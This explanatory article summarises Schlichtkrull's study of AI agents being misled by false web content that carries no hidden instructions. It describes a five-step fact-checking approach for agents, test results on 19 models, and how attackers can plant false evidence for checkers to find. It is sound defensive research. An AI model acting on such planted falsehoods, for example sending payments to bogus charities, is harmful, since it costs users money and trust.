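Defences that scan for hidden instructions won't catch this material, because it contains none. An agent also can't reliably recognise a lie from its wording. Schlichtkrull therefore argues that agents should work like professional fact-checkers, in five steps. Suppose a user asks an agent to donate £50 to help earthquake survivors, and the agent finds a charity's website.

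1. It chooses which claims to check. Checking takes time and money, so it might accept that the earthquake happened and concentrate on whether the charity exists.
2. It looks for evidence elsewhere, such as an official register or an earlier fact-check, since false claims often recur.
3. It investigates the sources, including who runs the website and how reliable they have been.
4. It decides what to believe, with a rule prepared for missing or contradictory evidence.
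5. It explains the decision to the user, who may notice a mistake.

In the second step, the agent looks for new evidence, but it still has to trust whoever compiled the register, and it may mistake several copies of one false story for separate pieces of evidence.

Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 invented cases of misleading content, covering charity, finance, health, law, politics and useless products. Each model had to decide whether to include a document in a summary for its user. On average, the models included about 88 percent of the documents. The most cautious model, Claude Sonnet 4, included 62 percent, among them all ten documents about bogus charities but none of the ten about health.

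A sentence refuting the document reduced the average to 39 percent. A critical description of the document's source reduced it to 15 percent, and using both reduced it to 5 percent. The description of the source worked better than the refutation for every model, possibly because a refutation addresses a single claim, while a source's bad reputation casts doubt on the whole document.

Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and source descriptions himself and gave them to the models, so these figures measure how well models use good checks, which is easier than finding them. Current automated fact-checkers judge only 60 to 65 percent of real claims correctly, and attackers can plant false evidence for them to find. The test also contained no honest documents, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score.

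Outside the test, most documents may be true. Suppose an agent reads 95 true documents and 5 false ones, and its fact-checker is right 65 percent of the time about both kinds. It will reject about 3 of the false documents and 33 of the true ones. If the agent checked only the most important claims, it would reject fewer true documents, but it would still misjudge many of the claims it checked. Schlichtkrull advises caution in giving agents risky powers, such as making payments, even when they check facts.

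Charity appeals are especially difficult because people give most just after a disaster, before anyone has published much about who is collecting. An agent that can't find evidence in time could ask the user to wait, or it could give the £50 to a charity that was well known before the earthquake, since a new website can't quickly acquire that reputation.
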